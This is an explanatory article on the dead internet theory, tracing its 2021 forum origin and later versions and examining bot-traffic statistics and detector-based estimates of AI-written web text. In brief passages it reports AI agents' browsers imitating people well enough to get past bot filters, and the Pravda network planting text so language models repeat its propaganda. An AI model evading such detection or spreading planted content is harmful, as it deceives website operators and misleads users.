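# The dead internet theory and the flood of AI-generated content and software

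## What the dead internet theory claims and where it came from

The dead internet theory is the idea that machines, rather than people, now account for most of what happens online. In its original form it is also a conspiracy theory, in which the US government and large corporations deliberately replaced the human internet and use the replacement to steer what people think and buy. The machines are mostly bots, which are programs that send web requests or run accounts without a person acting each time. Many bots do routine, useful work, such as visiting millions of pages so that a search engine can list them. An account that posts the same compliment under a thousand photographs is also a bot.

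The theory took shape on small forums around 2020 and 2021. It spread much further after late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and anyone could produce fluent text in seconds. Many writers have since dropped the claim of a conspiracy but kept the rest of the theory. People who argue about whether the theory is true are therefore often arguing about very different claims.

### The 2021 post

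On January 5, 2021, a user called IlluminatiPirate started a thread titled "Dead Internet Theory: Most of the Internet is Fake" on Agora Road's Macintosh Cafe, an obscure web forum. The user claimed to be building on earlier posts there and on Wizardchan, an imageboard (a forum where mostly anonymous users post pictures and short messages). Imageboards tend to delete old threads as new ones arrive, so the first version of the theory is hard to find. According to The Spectator's *The internet is dying and so are we*, the idea reached the /x/ board of 4chan, the best-known imageboard, in 2020. Tec de Monterrey's *The Dead Internet Theory*, a university explainer, puts the origin more than ten years back. That earlier date may confuse the year the theory appeared with the year its believers say the internet died, which Prospect gives as 2015 or 2016.

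Much of the post is a complaint about boredom. "The Internet feels empty and devoid of people," IlluminatiPirate wrote, in a passage quoted in IFLScience's *Dead Internet Theory*. Compared with 2007 it was "entirely sterile", and despite its apparent size it was "like a hot air balloon with nothing inside". IlluminatiPirate claimed that AI had made much of the content people took for human work, that bots had spread it, and that influencers paid by corporations in league with the government may have helped. The argument leads to the accusation, reproduced in Boing Boing's *The weird new conspiracy theory that the Internet has been dead* (2021), that the US government is engaged in "artificial intelligence powered gaslighting of the entire world population". This was IlluminatiPirate's main claim, and the disappearance of people was the setup for it, but most people who invoke the theory today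 leave out the accusation against the government.

The dates are a problem for the original version of the theory. *What to Know About the “Dead Internet” Theory*, a Time magazine explainer reposted by Mykonos Ticker, points out that the post came almost two years before ChatGPT. IlluminatiPirate dated the internet's death even earlier, to 2016 or early 2017, when no publicly available program could write a convincing page of prose on request. Spam, fake clicks and hastily rewritten articles were common by then, but AI authors working at the scale of the whole web were not. A believer can reply that the government had secret systems far ahead of the public ones, but that explains the missing evidence by assuming a second secret.

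### The "Inversion"

IlluminatiPirate's post drew on real reporting, citing "How Much of the Internet Is Fake?", an article Max Read published in New York magazine in December 2018. Read began with internet traffic, and *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're a Bot* (Gillespie, 2018) highlighted the article's most widely repeated figure, that people generated less than 60 percent of traffic in most years. Much of Read's other material concerned advertising fraud, which Read explained in an On the Media radio interview, *When the Internet Is Mostly Fake*. Advertisers now seldom deal directly with a publication. Instead, an ad exchange runs a very fast auction across many websites to determine an advertisement's price and where it will appear. Purely for money, a fraudster can build a site that resembles The Economist or Vogue, send it scripts that pose as readers, have some of them move a fake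 cursor across the page, and bill the advertiser for the visits.

The article also introduced the term "the Inversion". In 2013, fraudulent bot traffic was flooding YouTube. The company's detection system used machine learning to sample behaviour on the site, learn how most visitors acted, and flag the minority who acted differently as probable bots. This method works only while people are the majority. The attack pushed bots to about half of all traffic, and YouTube's engineers worried that the system would begin to treat bots as legitimate visitors and filter out the humans. They called that tipping point the Inversion.

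The Inversion never quite happened on YouTube, as Read told On the Media. Read used the word for something else, a loss of confidence in one's own judgement online. In a passage of the article that circulated on the Interesting People mailing list, Read wrote that the internet had passed the Inversion in a "perceptual sense", since bots already outnumbered people in most years. The theory's best-documented source therefore contains a measurement of traffic, an account of a problem that YouTube narrowly avoided, and Read's description of losing confidence in one's own judgement. IlluminatiPirate turned these into a claim that the internet had changed at a particular time and that someone was to blame.

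The Atlantic brought the idea to a general audience. Kaitlyn Tiffany, who had come across the thread in January, published *The 'Dead-Internet Theory' Is Wrong but Feels True* there on August 31, 2021, and Built In's *What Is the Dead Internet Theory?* traces the theory's mainstream attention to that essay. It opens with a Twitter search for the phrase "i hate texting," which turned up a string of accounts with girlish names and glowing hearts or orbs for profile pictures. All had posted near-identical lines about wanting to hold hands or kiss instead, and the three that Tiffany quotes had collected roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 48,000 likes. This kind of evidence is ambiguous, because bots may have written the posts or people may have copied a formula that worked, and the likes could have come from either.

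Tiffany's verdict is in the headline, though The Week's *What is the dead internet theory?* quotes her concession that this conspiracy theory, unlike many others, "has a morsel of truth to it". Boing Boing located that truth in the commercial half of the theory. Companies do openly use masses of data and automated systems to sell things, and one can object to that without believing that someone is secretly in control.

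### How the theory changed after ChatGPT

Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text or code on request, changed the theory's standing. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on one. Writing in The New Atlantis in 2023, Robert Mariani described the theory as half conspiracy theory and half "creepypasta", an internet horror story that its readers help to write and only partly believe. He considered it fun but not true, "at least not yet". The worry was that a bot could pass for a person in an ordinary exchange without matching a human mind, and that text good enough to fool people would also get past spam filters. Mariani pointed to AutoGPT, an early AI agent, which is an AI system that completes a task by taking a series of actions, such as opening pages or editing files. A program that can search, write and publish by itself can also run a social media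 account. Mariani imagined that by 2026 the big platforms would be behind paid memberships and identity checks, while bots spread unchecked on open sites such as Reddit.

The term "AI slop" came into use soon afterwards for low-effort AI-generated material published in bulk, usually for attention or money. Prospect called it the "spiritual successor to email spam". By 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian were both publicly referring to the dead internet theory.

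Academic writers also took up the theory and defined it in different ways. Yoshija Walter's opinion column in the journal AI & Society (2024) has been influential, partly because later papers borrow its definition. A long argument between two editors on Wikipedia's *Talk:Dead Internet theory* quotes its key sentences. Walter writes that the theory "posits that the internet is predominantly populated by AI-generated content", with human activity reduced to isolated instances, and that what was once speculation "can now be observed first-hand". This definition leaves out the government but keeps the claim that most of the internet is AI-generated, which seeing a lot of AI content first-hand does not establish.

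Carlos Diaz Ruiz distinguishes two versions of the conspiracy theory in a chapter of *Market-Oriented Disinformation Research* (2025). In the "weak" version, an elite uses bots to shape public debate. In the "strong" version, society has already collapsed in some catastrophe, and an entity, perhaps aliens or a very advanced AI, keeps people connected so that they will not notice. Researchers can investigate the weak version with ordinary methods. No evidence gathered online could disprove the strong version, since the entity would control all of it, but the fact that society still functions offline is strong evidence against it.

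In the January 2026 issue of Computer magazine, the computer scientist Hal Berghel, by contrast, proposed what Berghel called a "leaner" theory, free of paranoia and politics. Its core claims are that algorithms and generative AI produce large amounts of material, that some people cannot tell it from human work, and that mistrust and misinformation follow. Berghel says that some of the internet's best features are "on life support", not that the internet is dead. The main example, according to UNLV, Berghel's university, is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that publishes synthetic fake news and plants text online so that language models will absorb and repeat it, a practice called "LLM grooming". Berghel argues that the core theory predicted this. That seems to give too much credit to a post that blamed the US government, though the general expectation of automated propaganda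 has held up.

IlluminatiPirate described something that had already happened, but in The Spectator the theory has become a forecast that the internet "will eventually" lose all genuine human activity. Accounts also differ on the theory's scope. The Conversation's 2024 explainer, *The ‘dead internet theory’ makes eerie claims about an AI‑run web*, says the theory "is not really claiming that most of your personal interactions" are fake, which is hard to reconcile with IlluminatiPirate's post about an internet devoid of people.

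Wikipedia's editors argued about this change in the theory's meaning in April 2026. One had collected some twenty recent articles and held that the definition had changed, so the encyclopedia should stop calling the theory a conspiracy theory. The other answered that most of those articles use the plausible half of the theory to get attention and never discuss the rest. The first editor is probably right about how people now use the phrase, but the second is right that evidence for the modest version doesn't support the full one.

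### Six separate claims

The versions above draw on six claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

| Name | Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Most web traffic is automated | A count of requests to websites, sorted by whether a person or a program sent them |
| Text | Most content is machine-made | A count of pages and posts, sorted by who or what wrote them |
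| Exposure | Most of what people encounter is machine-made | A record of what people actually see, hear or use |
| Accounts | Many of the accounts people meet are machines | A check of who runs the profiles behind posts, replies and likes |
| Quality | The result is worse | A comparison of accuracy, usefulness or variety |
| Intent | Someone coordinates it | Proof of common direction, such as orders, payments or shared control |

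People confuse these claims most easily when they start from traffic, because traffic figures are the easiest to find. Suppose a cook runs a website with a hundred recipes, all written by the cook. In one day, 400 people open one recipe each, and programs from search engines and AI companies fetch 600 pages, some to index them and some to copy them. Automated traffic is then 60 percent of the total, so the traffic claim is true of this site. But the cook wrote all the recipes, so nothing the visitors read was machine-made.

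Similarly, either the text claim or the exposure claim can be true without the other. A spammer who publishes a million pages that nobody opens changes the make-up of the web but hardly affects what people see. Conversely, a single AI-generated video at the top of a popular feed can reach more people than thousands of human posts below it.

The claim about accounts is easier to satisfy and harder to refute than the three before it, because it requires only "many" and not "most". Quality and intent are separate questions. A machine-written page may be better than the human one it displaces, and human writers were padding articles to rank higher in search results well before LLMs existed. The advertising fraud that Read described shows how thousands of unconnected people chasing the same money could fill a network with fakes. Conversely, a government could run a real and well-organised bot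 campaign that makes up only a tiny share of all activity.

The versions in the table share rather little. IlluminatiPirate made nearly all of the claims listed, and intent was central to them. Walter's definition is based on text. Berghel's narrower theory is mostly about quality and trust, and doesn't require most of anything online to be artificial. Diaz Ruiz's weak version could be true even if people wrote almost all of the internet's content.

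### The parallel claim about software

People now make a similar complaint about software. LLMs can write code, which lets someone build an app without knowing how to program. In February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for making software by describing it to an AI tool and accepting the code with little or no review. The person types what the app should do, runs the result, describes whatever looks wrong, and repeats this until it seems to work, perhaps without ever reading the code.

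The complaint is that this produces heaps of software that nobody wants and nobody looks after. It comes mainly from professional developers, from the volunteers who maintain open-source projects (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse) and from technology writers. It is several years younger than the dead internet theory. It has no founding text to compare with the Agora Road post, and usually no villain either. It too consists of separate claims:

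- Supply: AI tools multiply the number of apps.
- Use: few of these apps find users.
- Maintenance: few of them have anyone who keeps them working.

A finished program still needs maintenance. Nearly all software relies on components that other people wrote. Those people find security holes and publish corrected versions, and the phones and browsers the software runs on also change. Somebody has to install the corrections and fix whatever breaks. Software is unmaintained when it is still available to users but nobody is doing this work, and it can run for years with a known security hole.

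One of these claims can also be true without the others. Someone who vibe-codes a tool to track the watering of their own houseplants adds to supply, has one user, and may never need to fix anything. Most statistics would count the tool as an unused app, but it harms no one. An app that holds fifty thousand users' home addresses and has no maintainer is far more serious, even if such apps are rare. App stores held plenty of unpopular and abandoned programs before AI could write any, so a low rate of use or upkeep among AI-built apps counts against the tools only if it is lower than the rate for hand-written apps, or if the extra supply makes the total burden larger.

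## How much web traffic comes from machines

The claim that most web traffic is automated is true by some measures and false by others, mostly because firms count different things and have data from different websites. Bots already made about half of all website visits in 2012, ten years before ChatGPT, so a high share of automated traffic is not new.

### What a request is and how firms classify it

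A request is a message asking a web server for one file. When someone opens a news article, the browser first requests the page itself, a file in HTML (the language of web pages), and then sends more requests for the photographs, fonts and scripts it needs. Opening one page can easily take fifty requests. A crawler, a program that moves from page to page copying what it finds, often needs only the text and may stop after the first request. Bots therefore tend to make up a larger share of HTML requests than of all requests. Some counts instead group everything one visitor does in a session into a single visit.

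A web request doesn't show whether a person or a program sent it, so firms infer this from clues. Imperva, a security company now owned by the French group Thales, cross-checks each request's technical fingerprint, the internet address it came from and the visitor's behaviour, according to Imperva's *Bot Traffic Report 2016*. Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors to speed up delivery and block attacks, gives each request a score from 1 to 99. *Bot classes*, a page of Cloudflare's technical documentation, classifies requests that score 1 to 29 as coming from bots and the rest as coming from people.

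A change in the scoring can therefore move the total even if nobody's behaviour changes. This probably happened on September 24, 2026, when the automated share jumped by about two percentage points worldwide and also jumped in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker, which analysed Cloudflare's public data in *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), suspects that Cloudflare changed what it classifies as automated.

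Detection systems can also mistake individual bots for people or people for bots. The Fortune article *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that browsers run by AI agents can imitate people well enough to get past filters. It also cites University of Bamberg research in which detection systems misclassified 7 to 15 percent of real traffic.

Imperva and Cloudflare can each observe only the sites that use their services, so both miss some of the largest platforms. Cloudflare sees far more than Imperva does. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Cloudflare employees Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, puts the company's coverage at over 20 percent of the web. Both companies also sell protection against bots, so alarming figures help their sales. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and Imperva has published a less alarming result, in its *2015 Bot Traffic Report*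 (2015), whose subtitle began "Humans Take Back the Web".

### Imperva's figures since 2012

The earliest numbers come from Incapsula, now part of Imperva. Smithsonian magazine's *The Majority of Web Traffic Comes From Robots* describes an Incapsula study of 1.45 billion visits to 20,000 sites, in which people made about 40 percent of the visits. In 2012, bots had led by one percentage point. Imperva later put the human share for 2013 at 38.5 percent, which leaves 61.5 percent for bots, higher than in any of its reports since. The bot share fell to 48.5 percent in 2015 and rose to 51.8 percent in 2016, which articles on the dead internet theory usually round to 52.

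Some of that movement may come from the choice of websites. For 2015, Imperva used 35,000 sites that each had at least ten human visitors a day. For 2016, it drew 100,000 domains at random, including sites with ten human visitors a day or fewer, where bots made 93.3 percent of visits. Crawlers and attackers visit nearly every site they can find, whether or not anyone reads it. On sites with at least 100,000 daily visits in 2015, the bot share was 39.7 percent. An average across sites is therefore a poor measure of bot traffic on the sites where people spend most of their time.

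Imperva's recent reports are hard to reconcile with its older ones. Thales' *Bots now make up nearly half of all internet traffic globally* (2024), a press release, put the automated share at 49.6 percent for 2023 and called it the highest since monitoring began in 2013, although Imperva had published higher figures for both 2013 and 2016. Imperva's *2025 Bad Bot Report* (2025) gave 51 percent for 2024 and said bots had overtaken people "for the first time in a decade", although Imperva's own figures had put bots ahead in 2016. The company may regard its older reports as a separate series, which would be a good reason not to combine the figures. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) gives just over 53 percent for 2025.

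### Cloudflare's 2026 figures

On June 3, 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced on X that bots had passed human traffic "for the first time in the Internet's history". He had expected this to happen in 2027. Osmonbekov puts the bot share at 57.5 percent of webpage requests. The live chart fluctuated considerably, and TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (2026) reported about 56 percent, with a high of 62 percent during the previous week. Prince conceded in a reply that the data was "a bit messy" (Elkins, *Bot web traffic has overtaken human web traffic, data shows*, NBC News, 2026).

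Cloudflare's own earlier figures conflict with the claim that bots had passed people for the first time. In its review of 2025, Cloudflare (2025) divided requests for HTML pages between people, AI bots, other bots and Googlebot, the crawler behind Google's search engine. Bots with no connection to AI began that year with half of all requests, seven points ahead of people. People averaged 43.5 percent over the year, according to PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic*, so the automated share was already about 56.5 percent, one point below the figure reported in June 2026. Cloudflare may have changed its method in between, but if it didn't, bots passed people earlier than Prince said.

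When files of every kind are counted, people account for most of the traffic. TechnologyChecker's figure for June 2026, from the same network, is 34.8 percent automated. *Cloudflare Radar Special Report* (Weiss, 2026) gives both kinds of figure for the first quarter: automated requests were 30.5 percent of all traffic, but more than half of requests for HTML pages. The HTML figure is closer to a count of pages opened, while the other includes everything a browser needs to display them. Both are fair measurements, but readers can't tell which one a headline about "internet traffic" is using.

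| Period | Whose network | Unit | Automated share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Imperva | Visits | 61.5% | Imperva |
| 2015 | Imperva | Visits | 48.5% | Imperva |
| 2016 | Imperva | Visits | 51.8% | Imperva |
| 2023 | Imperva | Traffic | 49.6% | Thales |
| 2024 | Imperva | Traffic | 51% | Imperva |
| 2025 | Imperva | Traffic | 53% | Imperva |
| 2025 | Cloudflare | HTML requests | about 56.5% | PPC Land |
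| June 2026 | Cloudflare | Webpage requests | 57.5% | Osmonbekov |
| June 2026 | Cloudflare | All requests | 34.8% | TechnologyChecker |

The figures in this table don't form a single trend, because the units and customers differ and Imperva's samples changed from year to year. Comparisons within one series are safer, and the recent ones show increases. In Cloudflare's count of all requests, the automated share rose from 30.1 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 35.5 percent a year later. This increase is most likely real, but people are still far from having abandoned the web.

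### What the machines are doing

In 2025, search crawlers generated 40 percent of the traffic that Cloudflare saw from "verified" bots, whose operators it had confirmed. Googlebot alone generated more than a quarter of that traffic.

Training crawlers copy pages that AI companies use to build models. One of them, OpenAI's GPTBot, made up about 7.5 percent of verified bot traffic. Training crawlers are hard to separate from search crawlers because Googlebot gathers pages for both purposes. Weiss and colleagues report that training grew from 22 percent of crawler requests in spring 2025 to 52 percent in June 2026. Cloudflare has since relabelled much of its historical data, moving requests from search to training. Using the new labels, TechnologyChecker finds a smaller rise, from 40.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 47.6 percent a year later.

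Bad bots try stolen passwords, test stolen payment cards, copy a competitor's prices or flood a site until it fails. In 2025, 53 percent of Imperva's traffic was automated, and Thales (2026) classed 40 points of that as bad bots and 13 as harmless. HUMAN Security, another firm that sells bot protection, found the rates of harmful and harmless automation only half a percentage point apart that year. The firms protect different customers and define harmful bots differently, so their results differ and neither split describes the web as a whole. Attackers don't need generative AI, since bad bots already made up around 30 percent of Imperva's traffic in each of the five years to 2016.

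The newest group of bots acts for individual users. Some look up a page when someone asks a chatbot a question, while AI agents also click links, fill in forms and sometimes buy things. Osmonbekov's headline describes agents as "growing by nearly 8,000%", a figure from HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), which reports growth of 7,851 percent between 2024 and 2025.

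HUMAN says only that agent traffic was very low in 2024, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Growth of 7,851 percent means that agent traffic became about 80 times as large. In December 2025, after growth had sped up through the autumn, agents accounted for 1.7 percent of "AI-driven" traffic, HUMAN's term for traffic generated by or for AI systems. Dividing by 80 gives about 0.02 percent, so the monthly level in 2024 was at most about one agent interaction for every 4,700 AI-driven interactions in December 2025.

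The later figure, 1.7 percent, is agents' share of AI-driven traffic, which is itself only part of machine traffic. HUMAN's chief executive, Stu Solomon, told MediaPost that machines make about half of all the traffic the firm sees, so agents made less than 1 percent of the total. In MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026), Solomon put agents' share at "about 2%" of online traffic, which looks like the 1.7 percent mistakenly applied to all traffic instead of AI-driven traffic.

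HUMAN's narrow definition of an agent, though, excludes simple lookups. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when people ask ChatGPT questions, makes such lookups and generated 31.8 percent of the AI-driven traffic in HUMAN's data. Detection systems may also mistake some agents for people. Prince attributed the June 2026 crossing to agents, and they may explain part of the rise since December 2025, when people still made 47 percent of the HTML requests Cloudflare counted. But agents can't explain why bots already made most of those requests at the start of 2025.

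### Why requests are not people

Suppose 100 people each open one web page. Five of them then switch to AI agents, which each open 20 pages to answer their user's question, while the other 95 people still open one page each. Machines now make 100 of the 195 page requests, or 51 percent. Bots have "overtaken humans" in traffic, even though all 100 people are still getting information from the web.

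Twenty pages is a plausible guess. In IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026), company researcher Sandi Besen says that a single question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches. NBC compared a shopper who browses five websites before buying something with an AI service that might browse 5,000.

The available measurements also show human traffic growing. Cloudflare found that traffic, excluding bots, was up to 19 percent higher in late 2025 than in mid-January. HUMAN found that human traffic grew by 3.1 percent in 2025 while automated traffic grew by 23.5 percent, so people's share fell. This growth in human traffic is evidence against IlluminatiPirate's description of an internet "devoid of people", but it doesn't settle the separate claims about text and accounts.

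### What this does to websites

Even so, the website in the example has a problem. Its costs have risen because it now serves 195 pages instead of 100, and only 95 of those go to people who might see an advertisement or subscribe, which is fewer than before.

A page view from a crawler can cost a site more than one from a person. People mostly read the same popular pages, which a site can keep in temporary storage near its readers. Crawlers also fetch obscure pages, which the central servers have to supply each time. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots made about 35 percent of its page views but at least 65 percent of its most expensive traffic.

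Many sites have begun to turn crawlers away. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has blocked AI training crawlers by default on domains new to its network. TechnologyChecker found that the share of crawler requests that succeeded fell from 80.5 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 49.2 percent a year later, while the share that returned an error rose from 10.2 to 35.8 percent. Those errors include missing pages as well as refusals, but missing pages alone probably don't explain the increase.

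Website owners used to tolerate crawling because search engines sent them visitors in return. Cloudflare measures this exchange by dividing the number of pages a company's bots crawl by the number of visitors its services send back. TechnologyChecker reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Google crawled about 5 pages for each visitor it sent, OpenAI 309, Anthropic 988 and Perplexity, an AI search company, 1,083. The ratios vary widely over time. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* put Anthropic's at 286,000 in January 2025 and 38,000 that July. They also exclude clicks that arrive without a label showing their source, so they probably overstate the imbalance.

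A crawler that copies an article for training doesn't necessarily keep a reader away from it, so a lopsided ratio doesn't always mean lost visits. Visits are more directly at risk when an AI summary answers the question on the search page. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of Google results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of those without one. They clicked a link inside the summary about 1 percent of the time.

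Pew's comparison doesn't prove that summaries halve clicks. Google tends to show them for questions, and a person who wants one fact may be less likely to click even without a summary. Traffic data from websites also suggest that summaries reduce clicks, but these data have limits too. Cloudflare found that Google sent about 9 percent fewer visitors to news sites in March 2025 than in January, but two months is a short period and the amount of news varies. Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic fell by as much as 40 percent in under a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories of site. That figure is the worst case, not an average, and comes from a company that sells publishers tools for charging AI firms.

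Google rejected Pew's findings, saying the method was flawed and the searches unrepresentative. In August 2025 its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that total clicks from Google to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier. Reid said slightly more of them were "quality clicks", from people who don't immediately go back to the results, but gave no underlying numbers. Reid also acknowledged that some sites were losing visitors while others gained. Google's total and the publishers' complaints can both be accurate if clicks have shifted from newspapers to forums and videos.

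Publishers who object have few options. Google lets sites keep their pages out of training for its Gemini models, but its search summaries use what Googlebot collects. Blocking Googlebot would also cut off visitors from Google, which Weiss and colleagues estimate supplies about 88 percent of all referral traffic.

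## How much of the web's text is written by AI

People had written most of the text on the web as of mid-2026, but AI's share is much less certain. Two studies that ran the same detection program on the same web archive put it at 10 percent and 33 percent of English pages. The share is higher among newly published articles, and one widely quoted count puts it at half.

Web pages rarely record who wrote them, so all these figures depend on AI detectors, programs that estimate from a text's patterns whether a model wrote it. Most of the figures also combine AI-generated text, which a model wrote outright, with AI-assisted text, which a person wrote and a model substantially edited.

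### How AI detectors work

Most recent studies use a trained classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. To build the one in *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) collected reviews, stories, news and educational articles that people had written before 2022, and had AI models write a counterpart to each. They also had the models edit the originals, with instructions ranging from "Fix any mistakes" to "Make it more descriptive", and calculated how much each edited version differed from its original. They then trained a language model to predict that difference from the edited version alone, because the original isn't available in real use.

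The resulting program gives each text a score from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI). Pangram, a company that sells AI detection and employs several of the researchers, released a small version called Open Pangram, which is free for non-commercial use.

Researchers have to choose a cut-off to turn such a score into a count, and the right one depends on what should count as AI. For their best models, Thai and colleagues used a cut-off of about 0.04 to separate purely human text from anything AI had touched, and one of 0.96 or higher to separate fully AI-generated text from everything else. Researchers using Open Pangram have chosen other values. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) classifies text scoring below 0.16 as human, above 0.63 as AI-generated, and in between as edited. The Pew Research Center used a single cut-off of 0.2, so a page scoring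 0.18 would count as human in its study but as edited in the 2026 paper.

The other main kind of detector measures predictability. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so another model can usually predict its text well. A detector called Binoculars measures how hard a text is for one model to predict, then divides this by how hard that model's predictions are for a second, similar model to predict. The division adjusts for subjects that are hard to predict whoever writes about them. This method needs no labelled examples, but formulaic human writing can also be predictable.

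The two kinds of detector make different mistakes. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tested Open Pangram and Binoculars on a collection of texts generated by many models, mostly from around 2023. Open Pangram caught 72 percent and Binoculars 73 percent. On essays and scientific texts that people had written with a model, Open Pangram caught 94 percent and Binoculars only 34 percent.

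Short texts and web formatting can also cause detection errors. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found that Binoculars wrongly flagged 35 percent of human texts of ten words or fewer. In one test, it caught every AI text, but only 89 percent when they wrapped the same texts in a web page's code. Pangram's commercial detector did not have this problem with the code.

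Tests on clean samples can also be a poor guide to how a detector performs on the web. In the largest test that Pangram published with its free model, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of human texts and Binoculars 10 percent. On English web pages from before 2022, Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram wrongly flagged more than Binoculars did, 4.5 percent compared with 3 percent. Different cut-offs may explain some of the reversal. Open Pangram's false alarms also cluster on particular sites, which suggests that page templates trigger them.

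### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of AI text that it correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human text that it wrongly flags. Anyone who knows both can work back from the flagged share to the true one:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 pages contain AI text, and the detector has a sensitivity of 72 percent and a false positive rate of 4.5 percent. It flags 144 of the 200 AI pages and 36 of the 800 human ones, for a total of 180, or 18 percent of all pages. The raw count is a little low because the misses outnumber the false alarms. The formula gives (18 − 4.5) / (72 − 4.5), which is 20 percent, the true share. If none of the 1,000 pages contained AI text, the detector would still flag 45 of them.

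The false positive rate is fairly easy to measure, because researchers can run the detector on pages from before ChatGPT and count every flag as a mistake. Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a large collection of real web pages known to contain AI text. Researchers generate their own samples instead, and have to assume that people who publish AI text use similar models and instructions. The correction also works only for totals and can't show which pages the detector got wrong. An error rate that is tolerable in a survey can be very unfair to a writer who is wrongly accused of using AI.

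### The largest estimate: about 24 percent of pages

The most thorough estimate comes from an October 2026 study by Visokay and colleagues. They drew 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of large web scans, using all 71 scans published between January 2019 and August 2026. They included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words. Open Pangram scored every page, and Binoculars also scored those containing English.

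The 30 scans from before 2022 showed how often the detectors flag human writing. To check that these flags were mistakes, the researchers ran Pangram's newest commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of those pages. The commercial detector flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593.

They then used a Bayesian model, a statistical method that starts with a plausible range for each unknown number and narrows it to fit the data. The model estimated the AI share and the detectors' error rates together, so uncertainty about the detectors widened the range of the final estimate. It allowed false positive rates to differ by language, page length, type of web address and number of incoming links. It also allowed each detector's accuracy to shift once after 2021, because both AI models and web pages have changed.

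In August 2026, an estimated 23.6 percent of qualifying pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, with a range of 22.9 to 24.4 percent. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The estimate assumes that the detector's accuracy shifted only once. With that assumption fixed, it stayed between 22.3 and 24.2 percent when the researchers varied other settings. In a small pilot, they instead let the false positive rate drift gradually from scan to scan, and the final share ranged from 9 to 22 percent, depending on how much drift they allowed. The pilot data could not show which version was right, because a rise in flags can mean more AI text or more false alarms, and the web pages alone aren't enough to tell which.

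Binoculars flagged only 8 to 13 percent of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the latest scans, which is another reason for caution. If Binoculars catches 34 percent of AI text on the web, as it did with the co-written essays, and wrongly flags 3 percent of human pages, then at 10 percent agreement the formula above gives (10 − 3) / (34 − 3), so only about a quarter of Open Pangram's flags would be correct. The Bayesian model's results instead imply that Binoculars performs far worse on web pages than in tests and adds almost no information.

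That conclusion is probably right, at least in part. Most of Open Pangram's recent flags could be false alarms only if human writing had become much more like AI writing just after ChatGPT appeared. Simple word counts also suggest a real change. In a Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that em dashes were about twice as frequent on recent pages as in 2023, and that "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled. People may have picked up some of these habits from chatbots, but that probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Still, the 24 percent figure depends almost entirely on one detector.

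### Where AI text is most common

AI text is more common on English pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026 it appeared on 32.8 percent of English-only pages, 20.2 percent of pages combining English with another language, and 17.0 percent of pages with no English. The gap between English-only and non-English pages had been less than one percentage point in February 2023.

The English estimate is much more certain than the non-English one. Across all reasonable versions of the model, the English figure stayed between 32.2 and 33.6 percent, while the non-English figure ranged from 13.3 to 18.4 percent. In tests, Open Pangram caught only 36 percent of AI text in languages other than English, and the researchers had no test material for the languages of more than half the non-English pages. The English figure was higher in every reasonable version, so it is fairly safe to say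 that English has the larger share of AI text, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

The type of web address matters even more:

| Address | Share with AI text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

The domains differ partly because .com pages are more often in English, but adjusting for language, length and links narrows the gap between .com and .gov only from about 24 points to 19. Bestvater and colleagues found the same order but lower rates, with 9.4 percent of .com pages flagged in the first half of 2026 and about 1 percent of both .edu and .gov pages. Their .gov figure comes from only 669 pages, of which about five were flagged.

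AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues divided sites into six groups by PageRank, a measure that counts incoming links and gives more weight to those from well-linked sites. AI text appeared on 11.6 percent of pages in the top group of about 900 sites and 27.5 percent in the bottom group, which covers nine-tenths of all sites. The two lowest-ranked groups accounted for 17.1 of the 21.7 percentage points by which the overall share rose after December 2021. Almost all of that came from AI text becoming more common within those groups, not from growth in their share of pages.

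About 30 percent of pages with at least 300 words contained AI text, twice the share among pages with fewer than 150. This comparison assumes that Open Pangram is equally sensitive to AI text on long and short pages, which may not be true.

None of these figures covers social media posts, comments or anything behind a login. Common Crawl can't reach much of that material, and many posts are too short for a detector to classify.

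### Other estimates

Bestvater and colleagues took a simpler approach to the same archive. They drew 10,000 English pages at random from each of 49 scans, ran Open Pangram on them, and reported the flagged share without correcting it. The share was 10 percent in July 2026, and 35 percent among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Only 10 to 15 percent of pages have a machine-readable date, and these are not a random selection, since news sites and blogs are probably more likely to date their work.

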